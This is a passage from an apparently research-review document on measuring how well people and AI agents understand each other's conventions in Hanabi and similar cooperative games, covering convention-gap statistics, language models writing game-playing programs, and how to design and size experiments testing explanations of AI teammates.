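| Rule-based AIs with one another | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The people who played with each other often did better by playing a card that looked riskier. On the same turns, the card with the lowest literal risk in their hand would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the card they played.

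Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, found a similar gap of 27.6 percentage points in a second collection of games between people. In the first collection, they also found 193 cases in which a partner's color hint pointed at one card and the player immediately played a different card that no hint had pointed at. Based on the literal meaning of the hints, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. The players were probably using a convention like the finesse.

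Both collections come from a website whose community publishes and teaches its conventions, so they don't represent casual players. A different group of people played the games with AI partners, so the ten-point difference between the two human groups may reflect the players' experience as much as their partners.

The rule-based AIs' hints did carry information, since most of these programs prefer to hint at playable cards. But 81.7% of their plays carried no literal risk, and four of the seven programs only ever played cards they could prove were safe. A program that plays this way has a gap of exactly zero, however much its partner's hints convey, so the result for the rule-based AIs is a poor measure of what their hints conveyed.

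Programs can have large gaps too. Off-Belief Learning trains agents at successive levels, each of which reads more into a partner's moves than the one below. The gap rose steadily from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, which is good evidence that the measure responds to the kind of interpretation it is meant to detect.

### Three partners with different reasons for hinting

The games between people and AIs come from an experiment in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (2017). Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba recruited players through social media and board game forums and had them play in a web browser with one of three agents. They didn't tell the players which agent it was or how it would behave.

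*Outer* tries to give its partner new information. It points out a playable card if it can, but otherwise it may hint at any card its partner doesn't fully know. Eger and colleagues explain how this can mislead people. Suppose a player holds four red cards, none of them playable. Telling the player that all four are red conveys a lot of information, but a person is likely to wonder why the partner gave this hint, conclude that one of the cards is playable, and play it.

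*Intentional* first decides which of the person's cards they should play, discard or keep. It then predicts what the person would do after each possible hint, assuming that people will play a card the hint points at if it could be playable. It rejects any hint that might lead to the wrong play or discard, and chooses the best of the rest. Eger and colleagues took this approach from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people expect one another's remarks to be relevant and clear.

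*Full* chooses hints in the same way, but also assumes that the person's hints have a purpose. If the person points at a card that might be playable, Full plays it.

Games between programs gave little sign of how useful Intentional would be to people. It averaged 12.6 points with a copy of itself, compared with 12.8 for two copies of Outer. Intentional gives purposeful hints but plays only cards that are certain to be playable, so it can't take advantage of such hints from its copy. Full can, and it averaged 14.6 points with Intentional but only 6.9 with Outer, whose hints it misread.

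People also did much better with the two agents that hint with a purpose. Eger and colleagues kept recording games after writing their paper, and Fukushima and colleagues analyzed 2,040 of them.

| AI partner | Literal failure probability of people's plays | Actual failure rate | Gap in percentage points | Share of hinted cards that were playable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 57.4% |
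| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 59.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 43.5% |

People took similar literal risks with all three partners, but the cards they played failed about twice as often with Outer. Yet Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the person's hand than the others' (39% compared with about 36%). Cards that people played immediately after a hint failed 30.8% of the time when the hint came from Outer, compared with about 8% when it came from Full or Intentional.

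The difference also appears when the same person's games with different partners are compared. The software chose a partner at random for each game, so some people played with more than one. Of the 69 who played with both Full and Outer, 57 had a larger gap with Full, and the average difference was 16.0 percentage points. Of the 64 who played with both Intentional and Outer, 58 had a larger gap with Intentional, and the average difference was 18.8 percentage points. The gaps with Full and Intentional did not differ reliably.

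These comparisons rule out the possibility that better players happened to get the better partners. But people chose how long to keep playing, and what they learned from one partner could affect how they played with the next. Eger and colleagues noticed that scores with Outer fell as people became more familiar with the game and the agents. They suggest that people had come to expect purposeful hints, which made Outer more misleading.

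Two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays, while the median participant played only two games. Leaving those two out changes the overall gap from 16.4 to 16.8 percentage points, and giving every participant equal weight lowers it to 14.6. Full and Intentional still have an advantage over Outer after either change. The overall finding is not due to two unusual players, but the exact figures for each partner are less certain than you would expect from the number of plays.

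### When the score and the gap disagree

The choice of scoring method affects which teams look better. *Strict* scoring follows Hanabi's published rule that a third failed play reduces the score to zero. Under *partial* scoring, which Eger and colleagues used, the team keeps the points it had earned.

| Team | Average strict score | Average partial score | Games ended by a third failed play |
|---|---|---|---|
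| Two people | 18.5 | 20.3 | 20.5% |
| A person and an AI | 7.2 | 12.1 | 57.4% |
| Two rule-based AIs | 10.7 | 11.7 | 26.0% |

The mixed teams scored 3.5 points lower than the pairs of AIs under strict scoring (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.5). They scored 0.4 points higher under partial scoring, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The mixed teams played riskier cards and lost more games outright, but they averaged 16.9 points in the games they survived, compared with 14.5 for the pairs of AIs.

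The AIs' average also depends heavily on which programs Fukushima and colleagues included. One of the seven, named Flawed, will play a card that has only a 25% chance of fitting. Flawed was on the team in every AI-only game that ended with a third failed play.

The score can also misrepresent how well people interpreted their partner's hints. People had similar gaps with Full and Intentional, but under strict scoring their teams averaged 7.2 points with Full and 12.1 with Intentional. Counting each player's failed plays helps explain the difference.

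| AI partner | Person's failed plays per game | AI's failed plays per game | Average strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.0 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Intentional | 1.4 | Almost none | 12.1 |
| Outer | 2.7 | Almost none | 2.9 |

People made fewer failed plays with Full than with Intentional. But Full also acted on its interpretation of the person's hints, and those plays often failed. Most of the team's failed plays were Full's, so a researcher who looked only at the score might wrongly conclude that people had trouble understanding Full's hints.

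A larger gap does not always mean better play. Full had a gap of 16.9 percentage points on its own plays, and 15.4% of those plays failed, while Intentional had a gap of zero and its plays almost never failed. Two copies of the level 5 Off-Belief agent had a smaller gap than the pairs of people but scored far more, averaging 24.2 points.

### Carrying information and changing behavior

A positive gap doesn't necessarily show that a person understood the partner's hints, because a message can carry information that the listener doesn't use. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish *positive signaling*, in which a message depends on what the sender sees or does, from *positive listening*, in which the message changes what the receiver does.

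Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play a simple game in which the payoffs changed every round and each agent sent a message before choosing an action. Each agent's messages came to predict its own next action, as if it were announcing its plans. They then trained new agents, but replaced their messages with random ones before the partner received them. The messages the new agents tried to send predicted their actions just as well.

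In the original pairs, changing a message had almost no effect on the partner's action in 89% to nearly 100% of games, depending on the size of the game. The messages had become informative about the sender's action by accident, because each agent used one network to choose both. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks, the relationship between message and action almost disappeared.

If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a convention gap that persists over many games means that the partner's choices signaled more than their literal content. The gap doesn't show that the player understood those signals. To show that a hint changed what someone did, a researcher would have to change the hint and see whether the person acted differently, which nobody did in the games with people.

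In the records, when people played a card within a turn or two of a hint, they usually played the card the partner had just pointed at, or the newest one if the hint had pointed at several. They did this 94% of the time with Full, 93% with Intentional and 90% with Outer. People therefore followed all three partners in much the same way, and the large difference in the partners' gaps probably came mainly from the quality of the hints.

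Following a hint takes little understanding of the partner. Fukushima and colleagues examined the turns when people playing with Full chose to play a card. They calculate that if those people had always played the card Full had pointed at most recently, 17.2% of the plays would have failed, compared with 14.4% of their actual plays. Someone who knew only this rule could therefore have done nearly as well on those turns. In games between people, the same rule would have failed 26.7% of the time, compared with the actual 5.3%, so those players must have been using something more subtle.

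An average gap can also hide mistakes in opposite directions. With AI partners, people sometimes played cards that no hint had pointed at. These plays failed 84.3% of the time, compared with a literal prediction of 72.2%. This is probably because the agents pointed out playable cards first, so an unmentioned card was less likely to be playable. People who played these cards missed that implication, but the overall gap was still positive because they did so well with the cards the agents had pointed at. In one test with Off-Belief agents, such errors almost canceled out, and a level 1 agent playing with a level 5 partner had an overall gap of only 0.1 percentage points. Yet cards that no hint had pointed at failed 19.5 percentage points more often than predicted.

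Fukushima and Puphal also prevented the Off-Belief agents from making certain plays. At level 5, about three quarters of the gap came from cards the agents played immediately after getting a color hint about them. Blocking these immediate plays lowered the team's score by only about 2 points a game, because the agents usually played the cards later. Preventing the agents from ever playing a card they knew only by its color lowered the score by 5.8 points.

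They also divided the agents' plays into narrower types of situation. Blocking the type that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.39 points, while blocking the same number of plays at random lowered it by 0.27. Blocking the top eight types together lowered it by 1.84 points, more than the 0.77 total from blocking each one separately. The agents could usually make up for losing one way of using a hint by switching to another, so a convention that contributes a lot to the gap may still have little effect on the score.

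## Written Hanabi conventions given to AI players

Will-Hanabi follows the H-Group conventions, a written system that newcomers learn in levels. The H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* explains how to find the one card that a hint is about. If the hint covers the *chop*, which is the oldest card without a hint, it is about the chop. Otherwise it is about the leftmost newly hinted card. A hint about the chop can mean either "play this" or "keep this", but a hint about any other card normally means "play this".

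Suppose the red, green and blue stacks have reached 3, yellow has reached 4 and purple has reached 2. A player with no earlier hints learns that the second-oldest of their five cards is a 4. Taken literally, the hint leaves the card's color open. But because the card is not the chop, the hint means "play this", so the card must be a red, green or blue 4.

A written set of Hanabi conventions explains how anyone who follows it plays. Researchers have given such texts to AI players and measured how well those AIs then play with a partner who follows the same conventions.

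### An instruction for the agent and the person

In an early experiment, described in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) trained some Hanabi agents with a two-sentence instruction to play any card whose color their partner had just named and to give color hints themselves. Other agents got the same instruction with numbers in place of colors.

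The language model GPT-3.5 first answered a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the instruction called for a certain move after a certain action by the partner. In one version of the training, the agent then chose the move with the highest value of

*Q*(move) + λ log *p*(move)

Here *Q* is the agent's estimate of the points to come, *p* is a probability based on the model's answers, and λ sets how much the instruction counts. At first, a move the model approved got a bonus of 0.15 points over one it rejected. Hu and Sadigh repeatedly halved this bonus during training, so the instruction mainly steered the agent toward one of several equally good strategies. Agents averaged about 24 points when playing with copies of themselves, with or without an instruction.

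Ten people then played one game with each of three partners, in random order. They read the instruction for only one of the two instructed agents.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained without an instruction | 9.80 | 5 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden from the person | 7.80 | 6 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown to the person | 18.70 | 1 |

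The two-sentence instruction raised the average score by almost 11 points. A lost game counts as zero, so these averages imply that games that weren't lost scored about 19.5 points without the instruction and 20.8 with it, so nearly all of the gain came from losing fewer games. The instruction told people how to read the agent's hints and which hints it would act on, and the score doesn't show which part helped more.

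The instruction helped much less when it was added after training. An agent trained without an instruction averaged 21.86 points when paired with agents that used color hints. When Hu and Sadigh added the language model's preferences to the agent's policy, the average rose to 22.04 at most.

Another approach is to have a language model read the conventions and choose every move. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pairing DeepSeek-R1 with the paper's own bots, which were trained on human games. Giving the model a description of the H-Group conventions raised its average score from 5.43 to 9.91 in two-player games, but only from 14.38 to 14.62 in three-player games. Each average comes from only 100 games. The median two-player score was zero even with the description.

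### Two hours to write a player

Chirra and colleagues had language models write a program that plays Hanabi. Each model worked through a standard coding tool, such as Codex or Claude Code, which let it edit files and run code. It had the rules of the game, a simple starting program and a way to test its work, but no internet access.

The model had two hours to write a program, have it play games with a copy of itself, and revise it based on the results. For each revision, the model had to record what it expected to improve, what happened, and why it kept or rejected the change. The model could not test the program with its eventual partners, so the instructions told it to choose the version most likely to do well with independently written partners, even if another version scored higher when playing with its own copy.

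The finished program then played without further calls to the language model. Each model did this six times, starting from scratch each time with a differently worded prompt.

For the comparison, the models also wrote programs after receiving the H-Group's Level 1 conventions with worked examples. When a hint covers the chop, one program that GPT-6 Astra wrote from this text records both possible meanings, "play this" and "keep this". It also estimates what its partner believes. If the partner's visible cards contradict that estimate, the program falls back on the literal content of the hints.

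Models given the written conventions also learned that their partners would follow them, while the other models were told to assume no shared conventions. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowing which system the partner used, especially as the models already remembered much of it. A third condition that named the system without supplying the text would have separated the effect of knowing the partner's system from the effect of reading the text.

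### The same text with different partners

The programs played with Will-Hanabi, the bot that follows the Level 1 conventions, and with the bots trained on human games.

| Model that wrote the program | With Will-Hanabi, no text | With Will-Hanabi, text | With human-data bots, no text | With human-data bots, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 | 15.53 | 16.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 | 18.60 | 17.75 |
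| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 | 17.02 | 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 | 19.34 | 18.17 |

The text added 5 to 11 points when programs played with the Will-Hanabi bot, far more than variation between runs would explain. Fable's programs came close to the 21.05 points that the bot scores with a copy of itself. The text also helped in larger games. With three players, it raised the average score of Astra's programs with Will-Hanabi from 11.94 to 22.72.

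The same text made little difference when the models played with the human-data bots. Two models gained about a point and two lost about a point, and most of these changes are well within the uncertainty of the averages. There was still room to improve, since these bots score several points more when paired with copies of themselves.

The text would seem an excellent explanation if tested only with Will-Hanabi and nearly useless if tested only with the human-data bots, because each test measures how well the text suits a particular partner. It describes Will-Hanabi's rules accurately but covers only part of how the human-data bots play. Dizdarević and colleagues explain that the people whose games trained these bots all used H-Group conventions, but combined and adapted many techniques from the collection. A program that follows Level 1 strictly may misread a partner who plays this way.

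The human-data bots may also need less explaining. Their choices depend on the whole history of the game, so they can adjust to a partner with different conventions after an unexpected move. This could help programs that have never seen the text.

When Sol's programs played with copies of themselves, the text lowered their average score from 21.93 to 18.59, even though it added 11 points with Will-Hanabi. Two copies already share whatever conventions the program contains, so they don't need the text to understand each other. Following it may have replaced a strategy that suited them better.

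The text's effect also depends on which model reads it, not just on the partner. When programs written by GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, played with copies of themselves, their average score fell from 13.82 points without the text to 1.54 with it. With Will-Hanabi, they scored less than 2 points either way. Claude Sonnet 5's programs also got worse with their own copies, falling from 16.80 to 11.47, but improved from 6.02 to 12.79 with Will-Hanabi. Weaker models probably made mistakes when they turned the rules into code. A low score with the text can therefore mean that the model failed to apply it correctly, even if the text was accurate.

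No live person played with any of these programs, so applying the results to mixed teams is an inference. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence of safe or effective cooperation with people. The text would probably help an AI play with someone who keeps strictly to Level 1, but it could do harm with someone who has never heard of the H-Group, because the AI would read unintended meanings into that person's hints.

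### Reciting a convention and applying it

Chirra and colleagues also asked the models 12 questions about what the Level 1 conventions are and 12 about what to do in particular situations, such as the hint about the 4. Another language model graded the answers.

| Model | Score for recalling conventions | Score for worked situations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% | 75% |
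| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 75% |

These scores suggest that a model can correctly answer questions about a convention without being able to apply it. But the grading accounts for some of the difference, because an incomplete answer about a convention could earn half a point, while an answer about a situation earned either a full point or nothing.

People face the same difficulty. Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, quotes a strategy document to dispel the myth that memorizing the conventions is enough to become really good.

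The questions tested what the models already knew, but the models that wrote the programs could consult the text and test their work for two hours. Sol answered correctly in only 42% of the situations, yet its programs scored slightly higher with Will-Hanabi than those of Opus 5, the older version of Opus that took part in the games. Sol may have understood the conventions better after reading them, or corrected its mistakes by watching its program play. Repeating the questions with the text available would have helped distinguish these explanations.

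The two measures also weight mistakes differently. A question about a rare convention counts as much as one about a common convention, but the common one affects many more turns in a game. A misunderstanding may have no effect on the score if the situation never arises, or may reduce it to zero by causing a third failed play.

A more direct measure is how often a program uses a particular convention. In three-player games, Chirra and colleagues counted chances for a simple finesse, in which a hint to one player prompts another to play a card that no hint has covered. Without the text, Astra's programs started a finesse at 0.35% of these chances and never completed one. With the text, they started one at 43% of the chances and completed one at 32%. Will-Hanabi completed one at 48%. This is good evidence that Astra's programs used that part of the text. The chance arose on fewer than one turn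 in 200, so the finesse can explain only a small part of the improvement in score.

### Training a network to follow the program

The programs followed conventions well but were weaker players than the best neural networks. Chirra and colleagues combined the two by training a network in self-play while also encouraging it to make the moves the program would have made. Training reduced the quantity

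self-play loss − 0.2 × log π(program's move)

where π is the probability that the network gives to that move. The network could still depart from the program when another move led to a better score.

| Player | With its own copy | With human-data bots | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained without a program to follow | 24.48 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Astra's program, written with the text | 21.53 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
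| Network trained to follow Astra's programs | 24.28 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The combined player did better than Astra's program with every partner. It scored more with Will-Hanabi than the 21.05 Will-Hanabi scores with a copy of itself, so 21.05 is not an upper limit on what a good explanation could achieve.

Following Astra's programs raised the network's score with the human-data bots by 10 points, while the text had added less than one point to the programs' own score. The 10-point gain can't be credited to the text alone, because the programs also contained whatever Astra had already learned about Hanabi, and programs written without the text had averaged 17.02 with the same bots. Training another network to follow those programs would show how much the text contributed.

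### Games without a written convention system

The models also wrote programs for two games for which they received no conventions. In OvercookedV2, the best programs scored higher in cross-play than every earlier method in all six kitchens.

Some programs worked out a partner's signals during the game. In one kitchen, a cook that couldn't see the order had to learn what its partner meant by standing in a certain place. A program by Fable considered 17 possible explanations, including that the partner was giving no useful signal, and revised the probability of each after deliveries.

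In the memory game Yokai, players inspect face-down cards and try to group them by color. In the nine-card version that requires players to remember what they have seen, Fable's programs averaged 6.9 points when playing with one another, and Astra's averaged 6.5. A small sample of human pairs averaged 5.7.

The models' training data might have included descriptions of these games. When Chirra and colleagues tested this, Astra couldn't name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens or describe their coordination problems. Fable and Opus 5.5 named all six, but neither could draw one exactly. In two new kitchens the researchers designed, Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77 points in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for agents trained in self-play. Remembered solutions therefore can't explain all of the models' success. The evidence is weaker for Hanabi, because the models had already learned most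 of its conventions.

Older models had done much worse. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on nine small coordination problems. The models either chose each move directly or wrote a program in one attempt, without testing it.

In one problem, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can either signal with a light or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. In one round, Gemini reasoned that the light should naturally mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Both models treated an arbitrary choice as obvious. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy made it rely on the light more, and it went from showing Bob the animal about 75% of the time to about 5%.

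Players made similar mistakes in a small version of Hanabi. The player receiving a hint often assumed that every hinted card would eventually be playable, as in the H-Group conventions, but the player giving the hint had not followed that rule.

The later success came from both better models and the chance to test their programs. Chirra and colleagues found that Astra's untested programs had higher cross-play scores than the strongest earlier trained agents in nine of ten games. Across three models, programs that were tested and revised did better than single attempts in 25 of 30 comparisons. But newer models aren't always better when they choose moves directly. In the animal game, Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol paid to show the animal far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

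Hayler and colleagues also tried a short text that gave general advice on playing with strangers instead of describing a partner's conventions. It told the models to avoid any signal if another would work equally well. Models given this text consistently paid to show the animal, which guaranteed 5 points. But in games where partners had to develop a convention as they played, the same advice led the models to keep choosing the safe option and never develop one.

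## Designing a test that isolates the explanation

Hayler and colleagues gave language models advice that guaranteed 5 points in the animal game without describing any particular partner. A page about an AI teammate could also help a person by giving advice that works with any partner. The person might also just try harder because they were given something to read. To separate these effects from the effect of understanding the teammate, a test needs a few more comparison groups besides people who read nothing.

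### Five groups

Suppose researchers want to test a one-page explanation of a Hanabi agent. The agent names a color to signal that its partner should play a card and a number to signal that its partner should keep one. A second agent does the reverse. The researchers randomly assign people to five groups.

| What people read | Who they play with | What the group tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Color agent | How well people do without help |
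| The color agent's rules | Color agent | The total gain |
| An equally long page with nothing about how the agent plays | Color agent | Attention and encouragement |
| The number agent's rules | Color agent | Advice that would help with any partner |
| The color agent's rules | Color agent, then the number agent without warning | Habit |

The empty page might describe who built the agent and when. It has to seem as helpful as the real page, because people can do better just by expecting help. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), people who believed an AI was helping them performed better and responded faster, even though the AI was fake and the researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes two earlier experiments that tried to create such expectations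 only by changing how a system was described. An explanation also describes a system, so it could have this effect whatever it contains.

People who read the wrong agent's rules may still learn something useful, such as that the agent's hints have a purpose. But the details will mislead them, so they could score lower than people who read nothing. The score difference between the right and wrong rules therefore shows whether the content matters, but it exaggerates how much the right rules help. The empty page is a better baseline for measuring that benefit.

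The group whose partner changes needs its own baseline, since the number agent may be easier or harder to play with. Some people who read nothing should therefore switch partners in the same way.

With two agents, A and B, researchers can also test each set of rules with each agent:

effect of the right rules = ½ × [(A with A's rules − A with B's rules) + (B with B's rules − B with A's rules)]

If one agent is a better player, or one page contains better general advice, that advantage cancels out, leaving the effect of matching the page to the partner.

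Two more measurements are useful. Researchers can test comprehension by asking people to predict the agent's moves without the page in front of them. They can also take the page away and have people play a last round with the original agent.

### Four ways to gain three points

The scores in this table are invented. Each column shows what the results might look like if a single cause produced the whole gain. People who read nothing are assumed to average 12 points with either agent and to predict 40% of the color agent's moves.

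| Invented average score | Encouragement | General advice | Looking up a rule | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Empty page | 15 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong agent's rules | 15 | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Right agent's rules | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| First games after the agent changes | 15 | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Later games after the agent changes | 15 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| Last round, without the page | 15 | 15 | 12 | 15 |
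| Moves predicted correctly after reading the right rules | 40% | 40% | 40% | 75% |

The simple comparison gives a three-point gain in every column. If encouragement causes the gain, the empty page works just as well. If general advice causes it, either agent's rules produce the gain. If the right rules help and the wrong ones hurt, people must be using the content.

People could be using the explanation page without much understanding of the agent, though. Someone who looks up "color means play" each time will keep doing so after the agent changes, and won't know what to do without the page. Someone who understands what the agent was trying to do is more likely to notice that its hints no longer make sense. Recovering after the change is weak evidence of understanding on its own, because a person might abandon the page after two failed cards without having understood it. It is more convincing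 if the same person also predicted the original agent's moves and kept scoring well without the page.

Real results will usually be a mixture. If the empty page raised the average to 13, for example, encouragement would account for about one of the three points. Researchers still have to check the page against records of the agent's play, because even a perfect match with the last column wouldn't prove that every statement on the page was true.

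### What each member can do alone

Researchers also need to know how well the person and the AI do separately. Nobody can play Hanabi alone, so the baselines have to be pairs of people and pairs of agents. In Quizbowl, the person and the AI can each answer the questions alone.

Few studies measure how well both the person and the AI do alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the 2024 meta-analysis, compares teams with people working alone in 1,955 results. Only 171 of these also include the AI's performance alone. On average, teams did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). But where the AI's own performance was known, teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). A researcher who compares teams only with people alone could therefore credit an explanation with an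 improvement when the AI alone would have done better still.

### What people believe about their partner

An explanation of an agent's rules also reminds people that they are playing with a machine, and that alone might change how they play.

In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had teams of three steer a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third the speed. The first 10 teams had three newcomers each. The next 12 had two newcomers and "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as a state-of-the-art AI. Alice was actually an experimenter who used a voice changer and had practiced the task a lot.

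The teams with Alice got through fewer rings (*p* = 0.0001), although they had an expert on board. The difference was significant for the medium rings (*p* = 0.03) and the smallest (*p* = 0.05), but not for the largest (*p* = 0.44). People who flew with Alice pressed their controls more often and talked less. They trusted her more with each of three sessions, but their teams still trailed the others.

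The belief that Alice was an AI may have caused this, but the teams differed in other ways. Alice used a monitor and keyboard instead of a headset, always controlled the speed, and had trained to behave consistently. Qin and colleagues also ran one kind of team after the other instead of assigning people at random. They analyzed 12 of the 13 teams with Alice but only 10 of the 23 all-human teams, excluding the rest for missed sessions or technical problems. A cleaner experiment would keep the same person at the same controls and tell only half the teams that she was an AI.

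That possibility is reason enough to tell every group in a test of an explanation the same thing about what the partner is. Researchers can also ask people afterward what they thought it was, or they can hide the partner's identity. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) hid it in its Hanabi experiments by giving people and agents random usernames and having the agents pause before each move, for longer when the choice was less clear. But a page of decision rules would reveal that the partner is an AI. The pauses also have to be the same in every group, because the Overcooked study that compared two agent speeds found that an agent's pace changes how a team divides its work.

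### A game that punishes misunderstanding

A game can reveal a misunderstanding only if the misunderstanding lowers the team's score. The false word in the game with three shapes did not lower it. Researchers can check for this before they recruit anyone by writing two simple programs, one that plays as if the page were true and one that plays as if its opposite were true, and pairing each with the agent. If both pairs score equally well, people's scores won't show whether they understood the page.

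The game must also leave room for the score to change. If people without the page already average 23 of Hanabi's 25 points, the page can add at most 2. If nearly every game ends at zero with or without the page, someone who has understood half of it will score about the same as someone who has understood none. The convention gap could still show a difference in single plays when the score doesn't.

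Will-Hanabi, the bot that follows written conventions, would be a good partner for such a test. Even without the conventions, most of the programs that Chirra and colleagues tested scored well above zero with it, and they scored much higher with the conventions, so scores could rise or fall. But a partner that strangers can't understand makes the explanation look more useful than it would be with an ordinary partner. The result would be good evidence about whether people can understand the page, but it wouldn't reliably show how much they need it.

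### How many games

Hanabi scores vary a lot from game to game, so a small experiment can easily miss a real gain. For two groups of equal size, the number of independent games each group needs is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores and δ is the gain to detect. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. With a standard deviation of 8.5 points and a gain of 2 points, each group needs about 284 games.

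The standard deviation depends heavily on who plays and how researchers count lost games. Some of the figures below are published standard errors multiplied by the square root of the number of games.

| Games | Standard deviation | Games per group to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief agent (level 4) with its own copy | 1.2 | 6 |
| Board game club members with two agents, keeping points after a loss | 5.3 to 5.5 | 110 to 119 |
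| Experts with two agents, scoring zero for a loss | 5.5 to 6.2 | 119 to 151 |
| 56 people of mixed ability with agents or human experts, scoring zero for a loss | 9.5 to 11 | 355 to 475 |

The first row comes from Siu and colleagues, who also paired the same agent with a range of unfamiliar agents. Its scores in those pairings had a standard deviation of 8.2, so someone who planned an experiment from self-play results would recruit far too few people.

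Letting teams keep their points after a loss probably reduces the variation, but it can also reduce the gain. For example, Hu and Sadigh's two-sentence instruction helped mainly by preventing lost games, and a lost game loses a team far fewer points under this rule. By the same formula, their ten games with each partner were about enough to detect a gain as large as theirs, but an experiment of that size would almost certainly miss a gain of 2 points.

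Several games by the same person are not independent, because good players tend to do well every time. If each person plays *m* games and the correlation between one person's scores is ρ, the number of games has to rise by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With eight games each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.1, and each group needs about 880 games.

| Games per person | People per group | Games per group |
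|---|---|---|
| 1 | 284 | 284 |
| 4 | 135 | 540 |
| 8 | 110 | 880 |
| 20 | 95 | 1,900 |

Having each person play more games helps only briefly, because each group would still need about 86 people no matter how many games each person played. Spreading the games evenly among people also matters. In the data that Fukushima and colleagues analyzed, two people made more than half of the human plays.

Comparing the true page with the empty one may require even more people. If encouragement accounts for half of a 2-point gain, the two groups differ by only 1 point, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many games. If each person plays eight games, that is about 440 people per group. A partner whose rules make a big difference is therefore worth looking for, even if it is less realistic.

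Researchers can also reduce the effect of luck by using the same shuffled decks for each agent. Some deals are impossible to win, so in the Other-Play experiment, Hu and colleagues had two people play each deck, one with each agent. The Other-Play agent's team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on 2 and lost on 3 (*p* = 0.004). Having each person play with both agents works less well for testing explanations, because what someone reads about one agent can affect how they play with the other. Researchers can instead have everyone play a few games before reading anything, then adjust the results for each person's skill.

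### Learning by playing

Those first games also teach people about the agent. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that experiments usually give people too little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis, in which people mostly made decisions with an AI's advice. The typical study had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback. Only 10 studies had any conditions in which people were told the right answer after each case, and only 3 of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over time.

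Teams tended to beat their better member, by 0.30 standard deviations (95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48), when people got both explanations and feedback. They did worse than their better member, by 0.31 (0.11 to 0.48), when people got explanations without feedback. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI is reliable.

This reading is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Only 24 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways. The work appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026. The press release, idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), says it is still unclear how far the findings apply to language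 models.

Most cooperative games give feedback automatically. A Hanabi player who reads that a color hint means "play" can try it and see whether the card fits. Explanations may therefore work better in games than in many advice experiments. But people who read nothing get the same feedback and may work out the rule themselves. An explanation that adds 4 points in the first game and nothing by the eighth has saved people some practice. Reporting the gain for each game separately would show this, while an average over all eight would hide it.

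The last round, played without the page, has the same complication. If readers still score 15, they have learned something, but people who never had the page may also score 15 by then. Only a difference between the groups in that round is evidence that the page has a lasting benefit.

In a referring game, researchers could test the effect of feedback directly by telling only half the players after each turn whether they had picked the right object. They could give half of each group an explanation.

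### Asking people to predict the partner

An alternative is to leave out the game and have people predict what the AI will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two such tests. In *forward simulation*, people study examples of a model's decisions and then predict what it will decide in new cases. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see a case and the model's decision, then predict what the model would decide if some details were different.

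They took several precautions that also suit a game:

- They tested people on different cases from the ones they explained, so that the explanations couldn't give away the answers.
- They measured how well people predicted the model from examples alone before adding explanations.
- They used equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so that people couldn't succeed just by giving the correct answer themselves.
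- They made people answer every question, because otherwise an explanation that covered only a few cases could look better than it was.

In Hanabi, the third precaution would mean choosing many positions where the agent doesn't make the move a sensible person would expect. Otherwise, a good player could predict the agent's moves without knowing anything about it.

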